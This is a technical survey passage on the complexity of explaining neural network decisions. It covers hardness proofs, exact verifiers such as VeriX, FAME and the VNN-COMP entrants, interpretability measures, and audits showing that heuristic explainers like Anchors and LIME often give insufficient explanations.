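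The construction needs a large difference in maximum output between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 = 20m/60 for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 for a formula of the second kind. A threshold of 19m/60 separates the two cases with a margin of m/60 on each side.

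The noise's effect on the output also grows with m, because a larger network has more weights, but it usually stays below the margin. An error in a single weight or bias changes the output by at most a constant times the error, and these constants add up to at most 23m. The average error is about 0.0004, so the total shift is on average at most about 0.009m. The margin is about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for m = 64.

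At this noise level, the proof needs a reduction whose gap grows with the number of clauses m. If unsatisfiable formulas guaranteed only one violated clause, the margin would be 1/6 for every m, and the bound on the average shift would exceed that margin from about 19 clauses on.

Suppose an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. One could then decide satisfiability by building the network, adding noise and running the verifier for at most 100 times its expected time. This method fails only if the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time, or the computer's approximation of Gaussian noise affects the result. The last two each have a probability of at most 1 percent. Such a verifier would therefore put NP in BPP, the class of problems with efficient randomised algorithms. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.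 The same conclusion holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each hidden neuron.

Soltanalian states the theorem for all inputs between 0 and 1, but the argument also covers Boolean inputs. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment is a Boolean input that exceeds the threshold, and it still does so after noise is added as long as the total shift is smaller than the margin. If every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses, no input between 0 and 1 exceeds the threshold, so no Boolean input does either. One can run the noisy network on the all-zero input and, if the output is 0, ask whether any change to the input flips the decision. The hardness therefore extends to robustness queries with k = n and to checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason. The threshold must be noise-free and separate from the final bias, as it is in Soltanalian's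 model.

The method also works for problems other than 3-SAT. Soltanalian notes that relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) + relu(xⱼ − xᵢ) equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so a network can count the edges between two groups of vertices using two ReLUs per edge. Maximising that number is also NP-hard to approximate beyond some constant factor, which gives a second family of networks that stay hard under noise.

Small experiments suggest that the proof's noise level is lower than necessary. Soltanalian combined independent blocks of eight clauses and measured how often the answer stayed correct under noise. With a standard deviation of 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the answer stayed correct in 69.5 percent of cases for one block and 99.1 percent for 128 blocks. At 0.063, adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100 percent, because the noise systematically shifted the maximum output in one direction.

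The theorem applies to networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, so it does not predict how long verification takes on typical trained networks. Training may produce larger margins or simpler structure than the formulas do. The theorem also does not rule out fast exact algorithms for monotone networks, for networks with a fixed number of inputs, or for cases where few neurons switch between active and inactive.

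## Solver experiments on trained networks

Researchers run verifiers to measure how long the two questions take to answer for networks trained on ordinary data, since the hardness results do not show this. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Nearly all of these experiments use real-valued inputs, but the methods also work for Boolean ones.

### Turning a network into constraints

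One way to build a complete verifier is to translate the network into linear constraints for a mixed-integer solver, which looks for numbers that satisfy the constraints when some of the numbers must be whole. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need extra work. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. A variable a that must be 0 or 1 then records whether the neuron is active, and four constraints force h to equal relu(z):

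h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. A neuron whose sum never changes sign doesn't need such a variable. In the four-feature network, only h₂ needs one, because its sum ranges from −2 to 1, while h₁ always equals x₁.

To answer a robustness query at x, the program adds a 0/1 variable yᵢ for each feature, a limit of k on the number of features where y and x differ, and the condition that y gets the opposite decision. The solver then either finds such a y or proves that none exists. It can also minimise the number of differences, which gives the minimum change directly. For a sufficiency check, the program replaces the limit with the condition that yᵢ = xᵢ for every feature in S.

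### Branch and bound

Solvers use branch and bound to try to avoid checking every combination. They calculate a range that must contain the network's output. If this range rules out a counterexample, they stop. Otherwise they split the problem in two, either by setting a feature to 0 or 1 or by assuming that a ReLU is active or inactive, and treat each part the same way.

The subset-sum network with s = 5x₁ + 8x₂ + 11x₃ + 17x₄ and target t = 23 outputs 1 only if s = 23. To prove that this never happens, a solver could split on the features with the largest weights first:

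| Features set so far | Range of s |
|---|---|
| x₄ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 28 to 41 |
| x₄ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 25 to 30 |
| x₄ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 17 to 22 |
| x₄ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₁ = 1 | 24 |
| x₄ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0 | 19 |
| x₄ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 11 to 16 |
| x₄ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 to 13 |

No range contains 23, so seven cases cover all 16 inputs. The number of cases depends on how early the ranges rule out a counterexample, and it can grow exponentially for hard networks.

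### Linear bounds

A program can get better ranges by bounding each uncertain ReLU with straight lines. For z between l and u, both 0 and z are lower bounds for relu(z), and u(z − l)/(u − l) is an upper bound. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the inputs that bounds the network's final sum. The ranking method for perceptrons can then find how many flips, or which free features, would push this bound past the threshold.

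In the four-feature network, the two possible lower bounds for h₂ give two bounds for the final sum:

h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3, using h₂ ≥ x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2

h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ x₁ − 1, using h₂ ≥ 0.

At (1,1,1,1), the first bound equals 1 and each flip lowers it by 1, so it stays at 0 or above after any single flip. This proves that the minimum change is at least 2. The second bound depends only on x₁, which proves that {x₁} is a sufficient reason. The first bound does not prove that {x₁} is sufficient, only that sets of three features are, and the second proves only that the minimum change is at least 1.

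Verifiers that rely on linear bounds alone are fast but incomplete, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a counterexample exists. Adding branch and bound makes these verifiers complete for ReLU networks.

Most verifiers let each feature take any value in an interval. A proof that covers all values from 0 to 1 also covers 0 and 1, so a set of features that is sufficient for real inputs in this range is also sufficient for Boolean inputs. However, a set that is subset-minimal for real inputs may not be subset-minimal for Boolean ones, because some features may be needed only to rule out counterexamples with fractional values.

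### From single checks to shortest reasons

With a complete verifier, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason using one check per feature. If the verifier runs out of time on a check, the algorithm must keep that feature, so the result is still sufficient but may not be subset-minimal. Even a subset-minimal reason can be far longer than the shortest sufficient reason.

A program can find shortest reasons by using their duality with contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features whose change can flip the decision. A set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. In the four-feature network at (0,0,0,0), the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, so the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₄}. At (1,1,1,1), these swap, and the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

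This duality gives lower bounds on the length of a sufficient reason. Since {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄} share no feature, every sufficient reason at (0,0,0,0) needs at least two features. The set {x₁, x₂} has two, so it is a shortest reason, and there is no need to check any other set. More generally, the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation found so far is never larger than the shortest sufficient reason.

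The algorithm from the section on shortest reasons relies on this bound. It proposes a set, checks it and adds a constraint from each counterexample. It runs faster if it first shrinks the counterexample by restoring original feature values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped. At (1,1,1,1), the empty set fails because of (0,0,0,0). Restoring x₄ and x₃ gives (0,0,1,1), so a reason must contain x₁ or x₂. If the algorithm then proposes {x₂}, the counterexample (0,1,0,0) shrinks to (0,1,0,1), so a reason must also contain x₁ or x₃. Only x₁ meets both constraints by itself, and the third check confirms that {x₁} is sufficient. The earlier run, without shrinking, took four checks.

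If time runs out, the size of the last smallest set is still a lower bound on the length of the shortest reason, and deletion provides an upper bound. A user then knows how much longer the reason found could be than the shortest one.

### First experiments and VeriX

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva applied these ideas to ReLU networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (online 2018, conference 2019). They encoded small networks with real-valued inputs as sets of constraints and computed both subset-minimal and shortest reasons. Later experiments on larger networks have mostly computed only subset-minimal reasons, which are easier to find.

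VeriX (2023) and VeriX+ (2024), by Min Wu and colleagues, find reasons for image classifiers with real-valued inputs. Their reasons are distance-limited, since each free pixel can vary only within a small distance ε of its original value. Both use Marabou, an exact verifier, and give subset-minimal reasons if every check finishes.

VeriX+ uses binary search to reduce the number of checks (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026, *FAME*). It checks whether half of the remaining features can be freed together. If so, that one check frees them all, and if not, the program divides that half again. When only one of 784 pixels has to stay fixed, this takes at most about 20 checks instead of 784. The saving disappears when a large share of the pixels must stay fixed, because the program has to find each of them separately.

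VeriX+ ranks the features using bounds on their effects, because the order in which it tries them affects both the running time and the size of the reason. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what one wants to learn from the explanation.

### Abstraction and refinement

Another way to save time is to run the checks on a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly and bound the error this can cause. For each class, the reduced network outputs an interval that always contains the original network's value. If the chosen class's interval lies above all the others whenever certain features are fixed, those features are also sufficient for the original network.

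If the intervals overlap, the program takes a possible counterexample and runs the original network on it. A genuine change of class proves that the feature under test must stay. Otherwise, the merging caused the overlap, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. A simplified example in the paper has three input features and three hidden neurons:

| Fixed features | Network | Chosen class | Other class | Result |
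|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 46 to 55 | 15 to 22 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 31 to 59 | 12 to 28 | sufficient |
| 3 | all three neurons merged | 17 to 59 | 4 to 28 | undecided |
| 3 | two neurons merged | 37 to 55 | 8 to 22 | sufficient |

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary deletion on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The inputs were real-valued and could vary only within a limited distance. The table gives the average number of features in the reason when the program reached its time limit, and the average time for a full run.

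| Dataset | Time limit | Size at limit, deletion | Size at limit, new method | Full run, deletion | Full run, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,180 s |
| GTSRB | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Both methods end with the same subset-minimal reason if they run to completion. If they stop at the time limit, the sets they have reached are sufficient but not necessarily subset-minimal. For one traffic sign, a full run took about six and a half hours with deletion and just under three with the new method.

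On MNIST, adjusting the amount of merging during the run gave reasons with 204 pixels, compared with 286 for the best fixed setting tested, which kept 50 percent of the neurons. A network permanently reduced to 10 percent of its neurons gave reasons with 507 pixels within the time limit, because the intervals were too wide. At 90 percent, the intervals were narrower but each check took longer, and the reasons had 373 pixels.

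The researchers also tested two methods that only sample inputs, Anchors and SIS. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 percent of its sets were sufficient on MNIST, 17 percent on GTSRB and 3 percent on CIFAR-10. SIS did worse, with 22, 6 and 0 percent respectively.

### Freeing many features at once

Features that are unnecessary on their own can matter together, so we can't check all the features in parallel and free every one that passes, even though that would be much faster. In the four-feature network at (1,1,1,1), freeing any single feature leaves the decision at 1, so all four pass a separate check. But freeing x₁ and x₂ together allows (0,0,1,1), which flips the decision.

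A program can, however, safely decide to keep several features in the reason at once. Suppose it has already freed some features, and freeing any one of several others would allow a counterexample. Those others must all stay in the reason, because freeing more features later cannot remove a counterexample. The program can therefore test them in parallel.

FAME frees features in batches by using the linear bounds themselves instead of a verifier's yes or no. For each rival class i, it computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the chosen class's score. Let Bᵢ be the value of this bound at the original input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that changing feature j can add to it. All the features in a set A can be freed together if

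Bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

The bound accounts for joint effects because it adds up the worst contributions of all the freed features. For each rival class i, this sum has a limit of −Bᵢ. With two classes there is only one limit, so freeing the features with the smallest contributions first frees as many as the bound allows, as in the ranking method for perceptrons.

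With more classes, choosing the largest batch is an NP-hard knapsack problem, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It repeatedly frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them, so their largest shares are 40, 70 and 30 percent. The rule frees the third feature, then the first. It cannot free the second, because that would raise the use of the first budget to 12. In tests with a single batch, the greedy rule was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver, and the resulting sets had fewer than nine extra features on average.

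Linear bounds are loose when many features can vary at once. FAME therefore calculates them for regions where at most m features change, frees a batch of features, and recalculates the bounds with the freed features allowed to vary. It then tests the remaining features one by one with linear bounds. The result is sufficient but not necessarily subset-minimal, because the bounds may be too loose to prove that some features can be freed. An optional last stage runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the remaining features and makes the result subset-minimal.

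Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four small image classifiers from the VeriX+ experiments. Each fully connected network had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs. Pixel values were real numbers and could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The averages exclude any of the 100 images per dataset for which the decision was already robust.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
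|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME found sufficient sets that were smaller than the subset-minimal reasons from VeriX+, though FAME's sets are not necessarily subset-minimal themselves. On the convolutional MNIST network, FAME's sets had 122 features, compared with 160 for VeriX+. Subset-minimal reasons can therefore be longer than the shortest ones on trained networks too, not only on networks built for hardness proofs. The size of this gap is unknown because the comparison includes no lower bounds on the length of the shortest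 reasons.

The paper describes FAME's sets as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they were 6 percent larger. For that network, it also reports an average of 243 features after a single batch, which is lower than the final average even though further batches can only shrink the set. The two averages may cover different images.

FAME also handled a network too large for the exact methods, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers. VeriX+ with Marabou always ran out of time or memory on it. A single batch of FAME freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated batches freed 476 in about 32 minutes, on a much more powerful machine than the one used for the small networks. The paper gives a lower average of 241 for the full procedure. By either figure, the explanation fixes more than half of the image and is only known to be sufficient.

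*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a variant that gives a guarantee against one chosen class. For a stop sign, for example, it looks for a large group of pixels that can vary slightly without making the network prefer "60 kph". It ranks pixels by their effect on that confusion and uses binary search to find how many from the top of the ranking can vary together. The pixels outside the group are then sufficient to rule out "60 kph", but not necessarily other wrong answers. A yes/no decision has only one other answer, so ruling out the chosen class is the same as ruling out every wrong answer.

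### Explanations over the full range of inputs

In the image experiments, pixels could vary only slightly. Ignatiev and colleagues instead let every free feature take any value from 0 to 1, which is closer to the strict definition for Boolean features. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 ReLUs, on each of 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. They ran the checks with the mixed-integer solver Gurobi on a single processor thread.

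They tried to explain 3,755 predictions, with a limit of five minutes per explanation, and succeeded every time. Each prediction received a subset-minimal sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation:

| | Mean size | Median size | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 19.7 features | 15 features | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| Contrastive explanation | 2.1 features | 1 feature | 0.06 s | 0.03 s |

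The solver counted a decision as changed only if another class led by at least 0.0001, so the guarantees ignore narrower changes.

Because the median contrastive explanation has one feature, at least half of the predictions have a minimum change of exactly 1. The sufficient reasons are longer. The datasets have 27 features on average, so a reason with 20 features includes most of them. Reasons for tree ensembles trained on the same data averaged only nine features.

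The contrastive explanations are subset-minimal but not always the smallest. In 20 percent of cases, the heuristic program DiCE found an input with a different decision that changed fewer features than the solver's answer. On one dataset with 58 features, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the solver changed 6.1. The deletion algorithm had stopped at sets from which it could remove no more features, even though smaller sets existed. To find the smallest change, the solver would have to minimise the number of changed features.

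Ignatiev and colleagues also combined the two kinds of explanation. Their conjunctive counterfactuals state which features to change and which others to hold fixed to guarantee the new decision. In the four-feature network at (0,1,1,0), changing x₄ to 1 while holding x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees the decision 1 whatever x₁ is. The program first finds a contrastive explanation and an input with the new decision, then a sufficient reason for that decision. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that there is always a subset-minimal reason for the new decision that contains all the changed features, so the program only has to test the other features.

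All 3,755 of these explanations finished too, in 0.31 seconds on average and 27.7 seconds at most. But on average they let only 17 percent of the features vary, and 22 percent of the explanations fixed every feature and so covered a single input. One cause was that the solver often returned an input just past the decision boundary. When the researchers required an input further from the boundary, the share of explanations that fixed every feature fell to 12 percent.

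### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition gives a broader picture of robustness checking. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. On the regular benchmarks, the most successful programs settled the following numbers of tasks:

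| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 1,872 |

Most of the best programs now combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The regular benchmarks included image classifiers with millions of weights, such as a residual network for small photographs that has 3.6 million. The largest network in the extended benchmarks was VGG-16, which has 138 million weights.

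The totals are weaker evidence about large networks than they seem, because many tasks were small. One sentence-classification benchmark had 1,080 tasks, and its networks had 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Most of the tasks also don't require finding the minimum change. They typically allow every input to vary slightly, whereas the robustness query for Boolean features allows a few inputs to change completely.

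The benchmark closest to the Boolean setting consists of 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, but a second output becomes positive when any input is fractional, and the property uses this output to exclude such inputs. The organisers know in advance which formulas are satisfiable, so the benchmark also tests whether the verifiers are correct.

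Such tests are necessary because an error in the program can make its proof wrong. Kaulen and colleagues recorded five wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, two from CORA and 55 from SobolBox, a program based on sampling. They also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples changed the network's output on one machine but not on another.

A network can be small enough for robustness checks but too large for finding subset-minimal reasons, because deletion could need one check for each input value. The benchmark with the 3.6-million-weight network allows 100 seconds per task, and its images have 9,408 input values. If every check took the full 100 seconds, explaining one image could take almost 11 days.

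These figures date from July 2025. The organisers scheduled the next results to be presented in Lisbon on July 24–25, 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### From one network to the next

When a complete verifier finishes, its answer is exact for that decision, apart from rounding errors and bugs. The experiments therefore show that particular trained networks are manageable, including all 21 small networks in the tabular study. It is harder to predict how long the next decision will take. In the tabular study, the times for the combined explanations ranged from 0.005 to 27.7 seconds, even though every network had 24 hidden neurons.

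The number of neurons in a network and the function they compute do not determine how hard it is to verify either. One benchmark in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces neurons that are always active or always inactive in the region of interest, which verifiers can treat as linear, with neurons whose state is uncertain. Branch and bound then has more cases to consider. The organisers allowed three times as long for the rewritten networks. So a network that passes a check within the time limit may have an exact equivalent that does not, and no number of successful runs guarantees that a verifier will finish on a new network.

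## What the results imply for explaining decisions

People often call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque, but they rarely define these terms. Barceló and colleagues proposed a definition based on complexity theory, in which one class of models is more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions take less computation to answer.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

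Let Q be a query, such as the minimum-change problem, and let C₁ and C₂ be two classes of models. C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable than C₂ with respect to Q if

- Q for models in C₁ belongs to a complexity class K₁,
- Q for models in C₂ is hard for a complexity class K₂, and
- K₂ contains K₁ and is strictly larger.

For example, the minimum-change problem is in P for perceptrons and NP-complete for ReLU networks. Perceptrons are therefore strictly more c-interpretable for this query if P ≠ NP. Under standard assumptions of this kind, the completeness results give the following winners:

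| Query | Perceptrons or ReLU networks | Decision diagrams or ReLU networks | Perceptrons or decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | perceptrons | diagrams | tie |
| Sufficiency check | perceptrons | diagrams | tie |
| Shortest sufficient reason | perceptrons | diagrams | perceptrons |
| Counting completions | tie | diagrams | diagrams |

The comparison with ReLU networks mostly agrees with common opinion, but neither perceptrons nor diagrams are best overall. Counting is equally hard for perceptrons and ReLU networks in general, but when the weights are small whole numbers, it becomes easy for perceptrons and not for ReLU networks.

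Perceptrons lose their advantage over ReLU networks on some other queries. Finding the smallest set of features that determines every decision, rather than a single one, is coNP-complete for both. The type of input also matters, at least for additive models, which are easy to analyse with yes/no features but not with continuous ones. Bassan and colleagues found no such gap for decision trees, tree ensembles or neural networks.

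Combining simple models can also make them hard to analyse. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that ensembles of decision trees or linear models are less c-interpretable than single ones for several queries. Its proof for shortest reasons starts from Shortest Implicant Core, which Barceló and colleagues also used for ReLU networks. This similarity is expected, since a vote among perceptrons is a binarized network with one hidden layer.

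The definition compares classes of models rather than individual models. The four-feature ReLU network and the perceptron with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1 compute the same function, and both are trivial to analyse, even though ReLU networks are harder to analyse as a class. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the chosen queries, and that a more robust definition would have to avoid this dependence. Their queries also concern single decisions, not the general relationships a model has learned.

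### Objections to the measure

Worst-case results may not reflect how hard it is to explain the networks people use. Exact solvers explained decisions of small tabular networks in a quarter of a second on average, although the general problem is intractable. Barceló and colleagues accept this point and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a class is in practice. However, the hardness persists under the obvious restrictions, with one hidden layer, with small weights and, for exact verification, with random errors in the weights. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what a developer can promise about every network in a class than to how long one explanation will take.

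Another objection is that interpretability concerns people, and the definition does not mention them. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they do not claim that their notion is the right one.

The focus on shortest reasons also assumes that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* describes this as "generally accepted", and *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) treats five features as normally enough for a user. But a short reason can still be unhelpful. The three white pixels that made a digit classifier answer 0 reveal a weakness in the classifier but don't show what a 0 looks like.

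The third objection is that easy queries do not make a large model readable. A decision tree for the parity of 30 features has 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion, because every path must test every feature. A ReLU network needs only 30 hidden neurons. If s is the number of features equal to 1, the sum

relu(s) − 2relu(s − 1) + 2relu(s − 2) − … − 2relu(s − 29)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. Finding the minimum change in the tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, which is polynomial by definition. In this case, though, it is about as much work as running the network on every input.

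Even in a small decision tree, the path an input follows can be a poor explanation of the decision. Suppose a tree for x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) tests x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn, and tests x₁ as soon as one of them is 0. For the input (1,1,0,1), the path tests x₂, x₃ and x₁, although x₁ = 1 is sufficient. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) notes that explanations taken from interpretable models are generally redundant in this way.

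Size is an alternative measure of interpretability, but it doesn't allow comparisons between different kinds of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) counts nodes for trees and non-zero coefficients for linear models, and compares models only within each family because there is no agreed measure of human comprehension. C-interpretability can be used to compare families, but it measures how easily a program can answer questions about a model, not how easily a person can read it.

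### What every explainer gives up

If P ≠ NP, no explanation method can do all of the following:

- run in polynomial time
- return only sufficient reasons
- always return a shortest one
- work for every ReLU network.

A method can have any three of these properties, sometimes trivially. For example, returning all the features is fast, correct and general, but useless as an explanation.

Finding a subset-minimal reason, rather than a shortest one, is still hard. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the network is constant, and it is then the only subset-minimal reason. A fast method that always returned a subset-minimal reason could therefore be used to decide quickly whether a network is constant, which is a coNP-hard problem.

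Existing methods make different sacrifices:

| Given up | Methods | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Propose-and-check search | A shortest reason, if the search finishes |
| Speed and shortest length | VeriX, VeriX+ | A subset-minimal reason, if every check finishes |
| Shortest length | FAME without its exact last stage | A sufficient reason |
| Correctness | Anchors, SIS, LIME, SHAP | No guarantee that covers every completion |
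| Generality | Ranking for perceptrons and for additive networks with yes/no features | A shortest reason for those models |

Users of FAME can also estimate how far, at worst, its explanation is from a minimal one. Boumazouza and colleagues do this with attacks, optionally followed by VeriX+. If freeing one more feature lets an attack flip the decision, that feature must stay in the explanation. Only features for which every attack fails might still be removable.

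Restricting an explanation method to one class of models can make it both exact and faster than general methods. For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes* reports that Anchors took 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP 99.58 seconds, both significantly slower than an exact algorithm. Darwiche describes another approach, compiling the model into a circuit, which works only if the circuit is small enough to build.

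### How the heuristic explainers work

LIME samples inputs near the one it explains and fits a linear model with few features to the classifier's outputs. SHAP weights each feature by its average effect when it joins different sets of other features. Neither method tests whether a set of features fixes the decision. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's linear model may not even match the classifier at the input being explained. That paper requires this match and proves that computing the lowest achievable error for neural networks is then NP^PP-hard.

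Anchors scores a rule, meaning a set of conditions on the input, by its precision, the probability that a random input that meets the conditions gets the original decision. It is designed to find the rule that covers the most inputs among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ (*MAnchors*, 2025). The default program estimates precision from samples and favors short rules because they tend to cover more inputs (*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, 2023).

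Researchers have audited Anchors for both high precision and strict sufficiency. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the sufficiency standard against the objection that Anchors aims only for high precision. It cites the original definition, which describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". By that description, an anchor should pass a sufficiency check.

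### Audits on boosted trees

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked Anchors and LIME on boosted trees, not neural networks. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small decision trees, in this case 50 per class. They used a logic solver to check an explanation for every distinct input in five datasets. LIME needs a target length, so they gave it the length of an exact explanation.

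| Dataset | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: sufficient but redundant | LIME: not sufficient | LIME: sufficient but redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 61.3% | 7.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 94.1% | 4.6% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 71.9% | 20.6% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 85.3% | 14.6% |

Anchors gave an insufficient explanation of why an animal classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile. It cited the viper's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins, but a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the classifier labeled it an amphibian. The exact explanation had six conditions, including a tail, which the toad does not have.

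Anchors did well on the lending data, where exact reasons averaged only 1.4 features. On the German credit data, its explanations averaged 2.2 features, while the shortest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3. Most of these explanations were too short to be sufficient.

The exact results also show that, on trained models, deletion can produce reasons longer than the shortest ones. On the German credit data, subset-minimal reasons averaged 9.0 features, 43 percent more than the shortest ones. On the adult data, subset-minimal reasons averaged 4.2 features and the shortest averaged 3.9. Computing a shortest reason for the German data took 63 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds to repair a wrong explanation into a subset-minimal one.

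These error rates are calculated over every combination of feature values, including unrealistic ones. In an earlier test on held-out data, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) found that a forerunner of Anchors was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. Over all combinations, neither method was clearly better.

### Audits on neural networks

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested the weaker promise of high precision on binarized networks, which had about 25 neurons per layer. They translated each network into a logical formula and used an approximate counter to estimate the share of completions that kept the decision. Anchors had a precision target of 0.95 and reported about 0.99 on average. For 300 inputs from each dataset, the average gap between the reported and counted precision was:

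| Dataset | All inputs | Inputs that change at most half of the free features |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the adult data, the true precision was therefore about 0.65. Part of the gap arises because Anchors samples near the original input, while the count gives every combination equal weight. But a large gap remained on two datasets when the researchers counted only nearby inputs. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) replaced equal weights with a learned model of realistic images in a task distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s. Anchors' explanations again fell well below the 0.95 precision target.

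Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much unrealistic inputs matter. They extracted rules from each training set, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married", and ignored counterexamples that broke a rule. On held-out data, the rules were more than 99 percent accurate on average. The audit covered decision lists, boosted trees and binarized networks on 62 versions of 24 datasets. For LIME and SHAP, the researchers treated the features whose weights supported the decision as the explanation. The table gives the share of correct explanations, before and after applying the rules:

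| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Many of the apparent errors thus depended on inputs that probably never occur, but about 30 percent of Anchors' explanations for binarized networks were still wrong. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary, so SHAP's high score does not mean that it found concise reasons.

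The rules also shortened the exact reasons. For the binarized network on the adult data, the shortest reasons fell from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average. The shortest contrastive explanations grew from 1.4 features to 2.2, because the rules excluded some of the easiest ways to flip the decision as unrealistic.

Exact explanations were also faster to compute than heuristic ones on these networks, the largest of which had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. An exact explanation took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. On the larger image networks in the solver experiments, Anchors was much faster than exact methods, but most of its sets were not sufficient.

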